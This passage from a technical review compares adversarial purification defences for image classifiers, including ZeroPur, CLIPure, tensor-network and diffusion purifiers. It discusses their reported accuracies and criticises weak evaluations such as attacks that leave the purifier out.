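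Ma and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained with the agreement task and purifier-blind attacks at 8/255:

| Correction | Standard accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Entropy only | 44.7% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Side task only | 84.1% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| Both, one round | 84.2% | 54.4% | 62.3% |
| Both, up to five rounds | 77.8% | 61.2% | 69.1% |
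| Both, with rounds and adjusted weights | 78.8% | 62.4% | 70.5% |

Entropy alone is a poor guide and ruins half of the clean images. Adding it to the side task raises accuracy by 11 points under PGD but not at all under AutoAttack, and lowers standard accuracy by about five points. The side task provides most of the robustness, and the classifier has to be trained on it beforehand. REAL avoids the blurred copy but loses ZeroPur's main advantage, which is that it works with an unmodified classifier.

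Ma and colleagues also added the two entropy stages to ADP, a purifier that uses a trained generative model. This raised ADP's lowest accuracy across seven attacks on a ResNet-18 from 76.1% to 92.1% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged. Entropy seems to work best when added to a method that already has a good direction.

### Steering towards a sentence

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the blurred copy with text. CLIP gives an image the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog.", has the vector most similar to the image's. CLIPure moves the image's vector towards that of a description without a class name, "a photo of a.", on the assumption that natural images resemble this generic description more than attacked ones do. On 512 ImageNet images and their attacked versions, similarity to the generic description separated the two groups far better than a diffusion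 model's score for the pixels did.

The simpler of its two variants changes the image's embedding, not the pixels. It rescales the embedding to length 1, computes the gradient of its cosine similarity to the generic text vector, takes a step of size 30 along the gradient, and repeats this ten times. CLIP then classifies the result. The other variant replaces the similarity with a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found the rescaling essential, as they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet without it.

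The text vector is the same for every image, so it contains no information about a particular one. The gradient of the cosine similarity is a combination of the image vector z and the text vector t. However many steps the simpler variant takes, it ends with some mixture az + ct. The score of class k, whose text vector is z_k, is then proportional to

a(z · z_k) + c(t · z_k)

The first term is CLIP's original score, rescaled by the same factor for every class. The second is a fixed list of offsets, one per class, multiplied by a number that depends only on how generic the image looked. Unlike a blurred copy, which carries evidence about the object in the image, the generic sentence can only favour some classes over others.

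Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a robust accuracy of 91.1% for this variant and 88.0% for the other, on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive AutoAttack at 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the test and measured 0.0% for both. Each purification step follows a gradient, so calculating how the purified vector responds to the input requires the gradient of that gradient. The original attack treated the purifier's steps as constants, the default in common software, and so searched in the wrong directions. ZeroPur also takes 60 gradient steps, so an attack on it can go wrong in the same way.

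## Measured results, settings and the comparison with plain blur

Liu and colleagues tested ZeroPur against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ZeroPur starts from a blurred copy of the input and takes 60 gradient steps to improve on it, so the natural baseline is plain blur, where the classifier labels the blurred copy. The steps make a large difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet plain blur reaches nine tenths of ZeroPur's robust accuracy.

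### What each step adds

Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy. The attack's budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain blur | 76.35% / 29.93% | 71.29% / 60.35% |
| Guided Shift alone | 49.56% / 58.82% | 63.38% / 65.72% |
| Guided Shift and Adaptive Projection | 92.56% / 69.62% | 71.88% / 67.09% |

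On CIFAR-10, steering the image towards its blurred copy gives 29 points more robust accuracy than classifying the copy itself. Adaptive Projection, which continues past the copy, adds another 11 points and raises standard accuracy, measured on clean images, by 43 points.

The gains on ImageNet are smaller. Guided Shift adds 5.4 points of robust accuracy to plain blur and Adaptive Projection adds 1.4. Standard accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than with plain blur.

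On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Guided Shift alone scored 30.4% on clean images and 34.4% on attacked ones. The full ZeroPur method scored 52.5% and 41.4%. With a larger WideResNet, it scored 64.9% and 34.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that ZeroPur does better on small networks because large ones have more complex feature spaces. But the purifier lowered clean accuracy by 19 points on the ResNet-18 and by 10 on the WideResNet, so the settings may instead have given up more clean accuracy for robustness on the smaller network.

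One way to combine the two accuracies is to ask how common attacks must be before the purifier does more good than harm. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.5% on clean ImageNet images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. If an undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even shares are roughly these:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
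|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blur | 36% | – | 8% |
| ZeroPur | 0.8% | 32% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, ZeroPur has a net benefit if at least one image in 130 carries an attack of this kind, while plain blur has one only if more than a third do. On ImageNet, the two methods are close.

### Why plain blur does better on ImageNet

The attack budget on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, but this can explain only part of the difference. In Cha and colleagues' tests, repeated smoothing kept 44.9% of ImageNet images correctly classified against PGD at 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget here. Plain blur on CIFAR-10 kept 29.9% at 8/255. The networks and attacks differ, but the larger budget should have made the ImageNet test harder.

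Image size probably matters more. A filter's width is measured in pixels, and each pixel covers a much larger part of a small image. A Gaussian filter with a σ of 1.2, Liu and colleagues' usual choice for this ResNet-18, halves the strength of a wave that repeats every 6.4 pixels. That wave repeats 5 times across a CIFAR-10 image and 35 times across an ImageNet image, so it may carry the shape of a leg or a wing in the small image but is more likely to be a texture such as fur in the large one.

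The same filter weakens a pattern of random signs by the same proportion on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the reduction depends only on the kernel. It therefore weakens the perturbation about equally on both datasets, but degrades objects much less in ImageNet images. Consistent with this, plain blur lowers standard accuracy by about 17 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on ImageNet.

AutoAttack stops once the label has flipped, which may also help the blur work. ImageNet has many closely related classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a small perturbation is often enough to change the label. When an image has only just crossed from one breed to another, the original label should be easy to restore. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from that of image size, which would require running the same attacks on the same photographs at several resolutions.

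### These attacks ignored the purifier

Liu and colleagues call AutoAttack a powerful adaptive attack. It adapts its step size as it runs, but in their tests it used no information about the purifier. They describe the attacks as aimed at the classifiers and use a separate one, BPDA, against the purification module.

The figures also show this. An unaltered image is always within the attacker's budget, so when AutoAttack runs against a whole defence, it starts by counting as failures any clean images that the defence mislabels. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed standard accuracy. Yet Guided Shift alone scores nine points higher on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones, and the small amount of random noise that ZeroPur adds could not produce a gap of that size. The full method also scored higher on attacked images in one test with an ℓ2 limit, with 86.6% compared with 81.5% on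 clean images.

A purifier can do better on attacked images because an attacked image usually lies just across a decision boundary from its true class. Almost anything that pushes an image away from its predicted class will therefore help an attacked image and harm a clean one.

The plain-blur baseline supports the same conclusion, because its score of 60.35% makes sense only if the attacker left the blur out. A Gaussian blur followed by a classifier is a slightly longer network, and AutoAttack can compute gradients through all of it. Attacking that longer network should bring an ordinary classifier's accuracy close to zero, as attacking the classifier alone does.

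### The baselines faced a harder test

The adversarially trained networks in Liu and colleagues' comparison have no purifier that an attack could leave out, so AutoAttack targeted the whole defence.

Nine of these CIFAR-10 networks also appear in RobustBench's tables, with the same standard accuracies. The robust accuracies match exactly for two of them. For the other seven, Liu and colleagues report robust accuracies 0.4 to 1.7 points higher, probably because they used the shorter version of AutoAttack. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard also gives a lower figure, 28.88%, for a network that Liu and colleagues list at 29.50%. These gaps are too small to affect the comparison, which depends on whether the attacker included the whole defence.

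DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, has a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet in the comparison. The DiffPure paper reports such figures for attacks that compute gradients through the diffusion process, so the attacker knew the purifier. ZeroPur reaches 68.6% with the same CIFAR-10 network and 67.1% on ImageNet, but in an easier test, so its 26-point lead on ImageNet is little evidence of which purifier is stronger.

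MimicDiffusion is the closest diffusion competitor on ImageNet. Song and Lai (2024) report an average robust accuracy of 61.5% for it, and Liu and colleagues list 62.2%. That is about 21 points above DiffPure. Either the purifier is much better or the attack on it was weaker, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

SOAP was almost certainly tested in the same way as ZeroPur, because its robust accuracy in the table, 66.6% with a ResNet-18, is far above the 3.7% that Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured. This makes it the fairest comparison. With a ResNet-18, ZeroPur leads SOAP by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on CIFAR-100. With the WideResNet, the leads shrink to 0.04 and 0.2 points, which is a tie. Unlike SOAP, ZeroPur does not require retraining the classifier.

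### Where the RobustBench leaders stand

The best networks in RobustBench's tables, as of May 2026, are all adversarially trained and much larger than the ones ZeroPur protects:

| Dataset | Leading network | Leader, standard / robust | ZeroPur, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 92.56% / 69.62% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 52.45% / 41.42% |
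| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% / 59.68% | 71.88% / 67.09% |

The two robust accuracies in each row measure different things, so ZeroPur's seven-point lead over the best ImageNet model in the last row doesn't show that it is more robust. Plain blur, at 60.35%, would also beat that model, even though an attacker can easily differentiate through a fixed blur in front of an ordinary classifier.

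RobustBench's rules exclude ZeroPur but would allow plain blur. AutoAttack would then run on the blur and classifier together, and robust accuracy would presumably fall sharply. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outside contributors and is meant to show the best known robust accuracy for each model, so an entry can drop in the ranking when someone finds a stronger attack.

A like-for-like comparison would also give the adversarially trained networks the easier test, in which the attacker prepares images against an ordinary network and the evaluator then shows them to the robust one. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only about one point of accuracy in such a test. If the current CIFAR-10 leader lost as little, it would score above 90%, some 20 points ahead of ZeroPur with its usual settings. This extrapolates from a much older network and a seven-step attack, but it suggests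 that someone who already has a good adversarially trained classifier would gain no accuracy by replacing it with an ordinary one and ZeroPur. ZeroPur is more useful to someone who has an ordinary classifier and can't retrain it.

### Filter strength and the classifier's training

How strong a blur is usable depends on the images the classifier was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network in three ways, which differed in data augmentation (the alteration of training images). The first used only the original photographs. The second used random cropping and flipping, which is the usual practice. The third added colour changes, greyscale conversion and Gaussian blur.

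These are the robust accuracies of the full method with a ResNet-18:

| Filter | Original photographs | Crops and flips | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 3 by 3 | 59.4% | 72.3% | 60.7% |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 34.2% | 64.8% | 44.6% |
| Median, 7 by 7 | 27.3% | 54.4% | 34.7% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.6 | 38.8% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.2 | 26.2% | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.8 | 20.5% | 60.7% | 67.9% |

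Standard accuracy varies little within each column, staying between 82% and 84% in the first, 91% and 93% in the second, and 90% and 91% in the third.

The network trained on original photographs does best with the weakest median filter, and any stronger one lowers its accuracy by 25 points or more. For the network trained with crops and flips, a moderate blur works better than a weak or strong one. A σ of 0.6 presumably leaves too much of the perturbation, while 1.8 gives copies that the classifier no longer recognises well. The small median filter scores 72.3% on this network, compared with 69.6% for Liu and colleagues' main result, and loses only 0.2 points of standard accuracy.

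Strong augmentation produces the highest robust accuracy, 83.8%, with 90.1% standard accuracy. With the ResNet-18, it improves results at the two heavier Gaussian settings but worsens them by 12 to 20 points with every median filter. The training images included Gaussian blur, so the classifier seems to have learnt to handle the particular filter that the purifier later uses. The table supports this explanation better than the broader one given by Liu and colleagues, that the classifier handles blurred images better in general.

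This weakens the claim that ZeroPur needs no training. The purifier itself isn't trained, but its best result requires a classifier whose training happened to suit it. Strong augmentation takes much less compute than adversarial training, since it involves no attacks, and it lowers the undefended ResNet-18's standard accuracy by only two points. But someone who downloads a finished classifier can't choose how it was trained.

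A fair baseline for ZeroPur's 83.8% would be plain blur in front of the same strongly augmented classifier. That classifier can classify blurred images, so blur alone should do much better with it than the 29.9% it reached with the ordinary classifier. Some of the improvement credited to ZeroPur may come from the augmentation.

A heavy filter can also sharply reduce accuracy on clean images. Raising σ from 1.2 to 1.8 cut the standard accuracy of the WideResNet trained on crops and flips from 91.8% to 36.0%, while the ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points. A possible explanation is that a heavier blur lengthens the coarse step on clean images. Adaptive Projection's penalty holds an image in place only while that step is short, so once the step is long enough, the fine step moves the image away. If so, standard accuracy can stay stable until the blur reaches a certain strength, and a defender who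 tests only weaker filters would miss the drop.

### Total variation in place of blur

Guided Shift does not depend on any particular filter. Liu and colleagues also tried total variation minimisation. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 69.6% to 76.0% with no change to the classifier.

DI2-FGSM prompted this swap. The attack applies random transformations, which a perturbation that works only at one exact size and position does not survive. It therefore tends to produce patterns that also survive blurring better. ZeroPur with blur still removed some of these perturbations, and total variation also did better against them. The attack was still purifier-blind, because its random transformations do not use any knowledge of ZeroPur.

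The result is a little surprising because in Cha and colleagues' ImageNet tests, total variation minimisation was a much poorer replacement for the attacked image than repeated smoothing. It may do better as a guide because a guide only has to lie in a useful direction, whereas a replacement has to be free of the attack for the classifier to get it right. A copy that keeps its edges also does less damage to the embedding of the clean image. Cha and colleagues used larger photographs and twice the budget, so the filters may simply rank differently on the two datasets.

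Total variation minimisation takes more computation than a Gaussian blur. The blur is one quick pass over the image, while total variation minimisation is an optimisation problem that Guided Shift has to solve again in each of its ten rounds.

### Choosing a radius without knowing the attack

Liu and colleagues usually set the purification radius to 1.25 times the attacker's budget, which is large enough for the purifier to reverse any change the attacker made.

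In a test, researchers can easily choose a purifier radius that covers the attacker's budget because they set both numbers, but a defender in real use has to guess the budget. Suppose a red value was 120 and the purifier has a radius of 10. If an attacker with a budget of 8 raised the value to 128, the purifier could bring it all the way back. If an attacker with a budget of 16 raised it to 136, the purifier could bring it down only to 126.

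Purification may still succeed, since it does not have to restore the original pixels. But a stronger attack will usually have moved the embedding further from that of the clean image, and the purifier can move it no further than before.

Setting a very large radius does not solve the problem, because a larger radius gives the purifier more room to damage clean images. A clean image has no perturbation, so its ideal radius is zero. The penalty in Adaptive Projection is supposed to prevent this damage, but someone also has to choose its weights. A smaller radius protects clean images better but weakens the defence against attackers who exceed the expected budget.

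Papers use the conventional budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 so that their results can be compared. A real attacker who cares only about the label, and doesn't mind if a person notices some noise, can use a larger budget. The informative experiment would fix the smoothing radius once, then vary the attack and test unattacked images too.

### Why the tuned weights matter

A grid search sets the weights of Adaptive Projection's two terms, the projection and the penalty. Computing a score that includes robust accuracy requires attacked images, so the chosen weights suit the attack that produced those images, just as Cha and colleagues' number of smoothing passes suited the attack they used.

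The weights also depend on the network. The projection multiplies one difference between features by another, so it would become four times as large if a second network computed the same features at twice the scale. The penalty would not change, because it uses rescaled activations. With the old weights, the projection would then outweigh the penalty on many clean images. This cannot be predicted from the second network's accuracy, so each classifier needs its own search for weights.

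The settings can greatly affect standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's was 12 points lower in the ℓ2 test than in the per-pixel test, and the WideResNet's was 19 points lower (72.4% instead of 91.8%).

The ImageNet result has moved as well:

| Version of ZeroPur | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2024 | 61.05% | 63.09% |
| Later revision | 63.77% | 67.42% |
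| Current revision | 71.88% | 67.09% |

Retuning is the most likely explanation for the last change. Standard accuracy rose by eight points while robust accuracy stayed almost the same, as would be expected from a better-placed penalty. The CIFAR-10 figures for the ResNet-18 are identical in the two revisions, so the algorithm probably did not change between them. The first change raised both accuracies at once and is harder to explain. Better weights, a different filter or a different radius could all have done that.

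In the first two versions of the paper, ZeroPur's standard accuracy on ImageNet was below plain blur's 71.3%. In the current revision, it is 0.6 points above plain blur, but this lead is far smaller than the eight-point difference between the two revisions. ZeroPur's lead in robust accuracy is more secure because it is around seven points in both revisions.

### Speed

ZeroPur processes 29.81 CIFAR images a second with a ResNet-18 and 2.04 ImageNet images a second. At those rates, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take under six minutes, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images take almost seven hours.

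Computing gradients takes most of the time. Each of the 60 steps needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, so purifying an image takes well over a hundred times as much computation as classifying it.

Diffusion purifiers are the more relevant comparison for readers who want high robust accuracy. ZeroPur takes about half a second per ImageNet image, while the two diffusion methods that Nguyen and colleagues timed took about one second and 47 seconds. Timings from different papers and machines are only roughly comparable, but ZeroPur is clearly much faster than the slow diffusion methods and no longer much faster than the fast ones.

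Plain blur adds almost no computation to classification, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy is too low for that to matter much. On ImageNet, ZeroPur's extra computation adds 6.7 points of robust accuracy against an attacker who ignores the purifier. A service that labels millions of photographs a day would need a separate machine for roughly every 176,000 of them to run ZeroPur, and might reasonably use blur instead.

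## Rebuilding the image from a coarse or low-frequency reference

ZeroPur starts from the received image and adjusts it. Other purifiers start from a version that contains less of the perturbation, such as a shrunken, noisy or blurred copy, and rebuild the detail. The attacked image is the only source of the photograph's true detail, but that detail is mixed with the perturbation, so these methods either copy detail from it under restrictions or take new detail from a generative model trained on other photographs.

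### A tensor fitted from coarse to fine

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, rebuild the image without a trained neural network. Their method, Tensor Network Purification (TNP), compresses the image into a tensor network and reconstructs it from that.

The description is a tensor train. Take one colour channel of an image 256 pixels wide and high. Eight choices locate any pixel: which quarter of the image it lies in, which quarter of that quarter, and so on. The tensor train stores four small matrices for each choice, and the pixel's value is the product of the eight matrices that its location selects:

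value = A₁(i₁) · A₂(i₂) · … · A₈(i₈)

Here i₁ to i₈ are the eight choices. The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. If no matrix is larger than 20 by 20, fewer than 10,000 numbers describe all 65,536 pixels. That is too few to capture every fine pattern, so the description keeps broad regularities and loses irregular detail. A tensor train that splits up the image this way is called "quantized".

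The usual fit minimises the squared difference from the given image. If that image is attacked, a better fit also reproduces more of the attack. Lin and colleagues compared several fits on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using an ordinarily trained WideResNet and AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Fit | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor ring | 94.3% | 1.0% |
| Tensor train | 87.3% | 36.1% |
| Quantized tensor train | 84.6% | 51.6% |
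| PuTT (quantized, coarse to fine) | 80.9% | 44.1% |
| TNP | 82.2% | 55.3% |

The tensor ring, which joins the matrices in a loop, copied the images almost perfectly and the attack with them.

TNP builds on PuTT, and has four steps:

1. Enlarge the received image to 256 by 256 pixels.
2. Shrink it to 128 by 128 by averaging blocks of four pixels, and fit a quantized tensor train to the result in the usual way.
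3. Enlarge the fitted image again by interpolation. This is the reference r, which Lin and colleagues call "clean-leaning".
4. Starting from r, fit a full-size image y to the enlarged input x with a different objective.

The objective in step 4 is

minimise over y: ‖x − (y + δ*)‖ + ‖r − y‖

where δ* is a change of at most 0.1 to each colour value. An inner maximisation picks δ* to make y + δ* as similar as possible to x, according to SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The first term then leaves y free to differ from x by δ*, so y doesn't have to reproduce everything in x. The second term holds y near the reference.

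In the reported settings, the inner search takes a single step of size 0.1, which shifts almost every colour value by about 25 on the 0–255 scale, unless the value reaches the end of its range. This shift is three times the attacker's budget, so the resulting δ* is not an estimate of the perturbation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as their reason for including the second term.

They argue for shrinking the image because averages of many values tend towards a bell-shaped distribution, and a squared-error fit works well with noise of that kind. When they enlarged 512 ImageNet images to 2,048 pixels across and then shrank them, the distribution of the perturbation's values did move towards a bell curve as the images got smaller. But in the accuracy tests they halve each image only once, after enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels across. The "coarse" version of a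 CIFAR-10 image is therefore still four times as wide as the original, so the averaging hardly mixes the original's neighbouring pixels.

On CIFAR-10, then, most of the benefit probably comes from the short description. The table also supports this. A plain quantized tensor train already reaches 51.6%, and going from coarse to fine with the usual objective does worse. TNP's new objective more than makes up the loss, but it beats the plain fit by only 19 images out of 512 and mislabels 12 more of the clean ones.

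The result also depends heavily on the classifier. With a ResNet-50 in place of the WideResNet, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2%, a difference of 18 points that Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the WideResNet. Placing TNP in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 67.7% to 72.9%. On ImageNet at 4/255, TNP reached 42.8%, compared with the 40.9% they list for DiffPure. They don't state whether AutoAttack computed its gradients through the tensor fit, so it is unclear how hard these tests were.

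### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purifiers degrade the image with random noise instead of a blur. DiffPure (2022) established the approach. It mixes the attacked image x + δ with noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step count t rises, so the image fades while the noise grows. A network trained on clean photographs then removes the noise gradually. At each step it estimates the noise, subtracts part of it, and usually adds a little fresh noise. The result is a plausible photograph that fits whatever remained visible.

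Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used 36 of 1,000 possible noise steps on CIFAR-10 in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*. With their noise schedule and the usual scaling of colours, the noise has a typical size of 16/255, which is twice the largest change an 8/255 attack can make but well below the contrast between most objects and their background.

Noise acts somewhat like a blur here. Pei and colleagues showed that how much it disturbs the phase of each frequency depends on how strong that frequency is in the photograph. By their formula, a frequency ten times as strong as the noise shifts by about 4 degrees, and one twice as strong by about 23. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so fine detail disappears first. Pei and colleagues stress that the noise damages every frequency, but relative to the photograph it damages the low ones least. The noisy image is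 therefore also a coarse reference, and the diffusion model has to reconstruct the rest.

Choosing the amount of noise is the main difficulty. On ImageNet, against PGD at 4/255, Pei and colleagues report these results for DiffPure:

| Share of the full noise schedule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 30% | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 40% | 61.7% | 41.7% |

Increasing the noise from 20% to 30% removes more of the attack with little downside. At 40%, the noise hides so much of the object that both accuracies drop.

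Wang and colleagues found that several light rounds of noising and denoising worked better than one heavy round, because a later round can remove what an earlier one left behind. But too many rounds let the image drift from the original.

### The attacked image as its own reference

To limit this drift, Wang and colleagues use the attacked image as a guide. It looks like a strange choice, but within an 8/255 budget the attacked image is very close to the clean one in its pixels, and no closer image is available. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next image. The guide shifts the mean:

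μ′ = μ − s · Σ · ∇D(xₜ, x′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the current image, x′ₜ is the attacked image with the same amount of noise added, and D measures the difference between them using squared error or SSIM. The number s sets how strongly xₜ is pulled toward x′ₜ. If the pull is too weak, the object in the image drifts from the original, and if it is too strong, the perturbation comes back.

The best strength changes during the process. Early on, x′ₜ is so noisy that it reveals little of the perturbation, so a strong pull is safe. Near the end it reveals nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues therefore tie the strength to the ratio of noise to perturbation:

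sₜ = a · 3√(1 − ᾱₜ) / (γ√ᾱₜ)

where a is a constant found by trial and γ is the attacker's budget. Over the 36 steps used on CIFAR-10, this weakens the pull about thirteenfold. A defender in real use doesn't know γ and has to guess it.

With four rounds of 36 steps, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attack at 8/255 computed without the purifier was 88.7% without the guide and 90.1% with it. Standard accuracy was 93.5% in both cases, so most of the protection came from the noise. The guide helped more at heavier noise, where accuracy dropped without it. On ImageNet, the guided method had a robust accuracy of 68.8% against the same kind of attack at 4/255 and a standard accuracy of 70.2%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 79.6% against an attack that approximately accounted for the purifier.

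### Following only the sign of the difference

MimicDiffusion, by Song and Lai, also uses the attacked image as a guide but changes how that image steers the output. Generation starts from pure noise, so the attack can affect the output only through the guide.

With a squared error, the pull on each colour value is proportional to its difference from the attacked image, which includes the perturbation. Song and Lai instead use the sum of absolute differences, whose gradient gives only a direction, up or down. Suppose an attack changed a clean value of 120 to 128. If the diffusion model's current estimate is 60, the clean and attacked images would both pull it upwards with equal force, so the perturbation has no effect. But if the estimate is 124, the clean image would pull it down and the attacked image would pull it up. The direction is reliable only while the estimate is further from the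 clean value than the perturbation could have moved that value.

For the later stage, when the estimate is close, they add another term. It compares enlarged versions of the two images:

guidance = −R · ∇( ‖x̂ − x′‖₁ + ‖H(x̂) − H(x′)‖₁ )

Here x̂ is the current estimate of the finished image, x′ is the attacked image, H enlarges an image fourfold in each direction, and R sets the strength. Song and Lai describe H as a non-linear operation that moves the images far enough apart for the sign argument to hold again, but the bicubic interpolation they name is linear. The difference between the enlarged images is therefore an enlarged copy of the original difference. The total difference grows because there are sixteen times as many pixels, but the differences at single pixels, which the sign argument depends on, hardly grow.

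The term still makes a large difference in practice. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was at most 22.8% with either term alone and 89.1% with both. With both terms but a squared error, it was 57.1%. Applying the guide only in the middle of the denoising, from half of the schedule down to a fifth, raised robust accuracy to 92.6%. The term may help because backpropagating through the enlargement averages the signs of neighbouring values. A perturbation that alternates between neighbours would then partly cancel, much as it does under a blur.

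The 92.6% is less than one point below the method's standard accuracy, which suggests that the attack hardly worked. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 75.5% for MimicDiffusion with the same type of classifier and the same attack and budget. Dai, Wang and colleagues used a different diffusion model, which may or may not explain the whole 17-point difference.

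### Keeping only the lowest frequencies

The whole attacked image is a risky guide because it contains the whole perturbation. Pei and colleagues use only its lowest frequencies. They had found that attacks barely change the amplitudes there and change the phases less than elsewhere. Their purifier, FreqPure, first adds noise to the attacked image. At each denoising step it then does the following:

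1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Split the estimate and the attacked image into amplitudes and phases.
3. Replace the estimate's lowest amplitudes with those of the attacked image.
4. Pull the estimate's lowest phases to within 0.2 of the attacked image's phases, about 11 degrees.
5. Recombine amplitudes and phases into an image, and continue the denoising from there.

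Copying the phases outright would copy part of the attack, while a tolerance leaves the diffusion model some room to correct them.

In the best settings for CIFAR-10, "lowest" means a distance from zero frequency below 3 for amplitudes and below 2 for phases. That covers only 25 of the 1,024 amplitudes in each colour channel and 9 of the phases, which describe little more than the overall brightness and a few broad patches of light and dark. The noisy starting image must therefore supply most of the information about the object. The printed algorithm starts from pure noise instead, but this is presumably an error. The text describes adding noise to the attacked image, and the few frequencies kept could hardly identify the object on their own.

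Small as the reference is, it helps. Pei and colleagues switched its parts on and off under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Reference | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 71.7% |
| Amplitudes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Phases | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both | 92.2% | 77.4% |

Using either the amplitudes or the phases alone adds about five points of robust accuracy. Adding the phases to the amplitudes doesn't improve robust accuracy further, but it restores three points of standard accuracy. On ImageNet, FreqPure reached 59.8% against PGD at 4/255, compared with 48.2% for DiffPure at its best noise level.

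FreqPure also kept purified images closer to the clean originals than DiffPure did. In embeddings from DINO, a network trained without labels, purified attacked images had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.877 with FreqPure and 0.820 with DiffPure.

The method's assumption leaves it vulnerable to perturbations confined to the lowest frequencies, like those Dabouei and colleagues made with their widest blurs. FreqPure copies from the attacked image at those frequencies, so the diffusion model would receive the altered amplitudes again at every step. Pei and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

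### Blurring, then restoring by super-resolution

Super-resolution networks turn a small or blurred picture into a sharp one. Dai and colleagues blur the attacked image and use such a network to restore the detail, without a guide or gradients.

The blur used on ImageNet replaces each colour value with the plain average of its 14 neighbours in a three-by-five-pixel window. This shrinks a perturbation of size 8 with independent random signs to about 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the blur averages blocks of only two by two pixels, because a wider filter would erase the objects.

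The restoring network is ResShift, a diffusion model built for this task. An ordinary diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into a photograph. ResShift learns to turn a degraded photograph into a sharp one. During training, the sharp image moves towards its degraded copy in small noisy steps:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ · e + κ√αₜ · ε

where e is the degraded image minus the sharp one, αₜ is the share of it added at step t, κ sets the noise level and ε is random noise. The network learns to reverse these steps. Because it starts close to its goal, it needs only 15 of them, where ordinary diffusion models may take hundreds.

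Dai and colleagues tested the parts separately and in combination on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the usual budget:

| Treatment | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rounding colours to whole numbers | 38.3% |
| Super-resolution alone | 41.2% |
| Blur alone | 55.9% |
| Blur, then super-resolution | 67.6% |
| DiffPure alone | 43.9% |
| Blur, then DiffPure | 65.3% |
| Blur, super-resolution, then DiffPure | 69.4% |
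| MimicDiffusion alone | 61.5% |
| Blur, then MimicDiffusion | 71.4% |

Software rounds pixel values anyway when it saves an image in an ordinary file. This rounding restored 38% of the labels, which means that many of these adversarial examples were extremely fragile and that other methods should be compared against 38%. Super-resolution alone added almost nothing to that figure, and DiffPure added very little. Both became effective when the image was blurred first. Their results were then within three percentage points of each other, so the blur evidently matters more than the choice between these two generative models.

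The network still adds 12 points to the blur's robust accuracy, and the full method's standard accuracy is 75.3%, about the same as an undefended ResNet-50's. Widening the blur window to five by five pixels raised robust accuracy by less than one point and lowered standard accuracy by almost five, so the network can't restore everything that a stronger blur removes.

Training the network further to undo this particular blur raised robust accuracy from 82.0% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 67.6% to 68.8% on ImageNet, the dataset used to train the original network. The extra training uses attacked images made with PGD and AutoAttack, so this version loses one of purification's usual advantages, independence from particular attacks. The evaluation also has a serious gap, because Dai and colleagues blocked gradients through the blur in the adaptive tests, even though it is a simple average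 that any attacker could include in the gradient calculation.

The method was also tested on images from AdvDiff, an attack that uses a diffusion model to generate misleading pictures from scratch. These images have no clean original, so there is no small perturbation to remove. On ImageNet, 42.2% of them were classified correctly after blur and super-resolution, compared with 24.8% to 26.7% after purification with four diffusion methods.

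### Enlarging and shrinking before the noise

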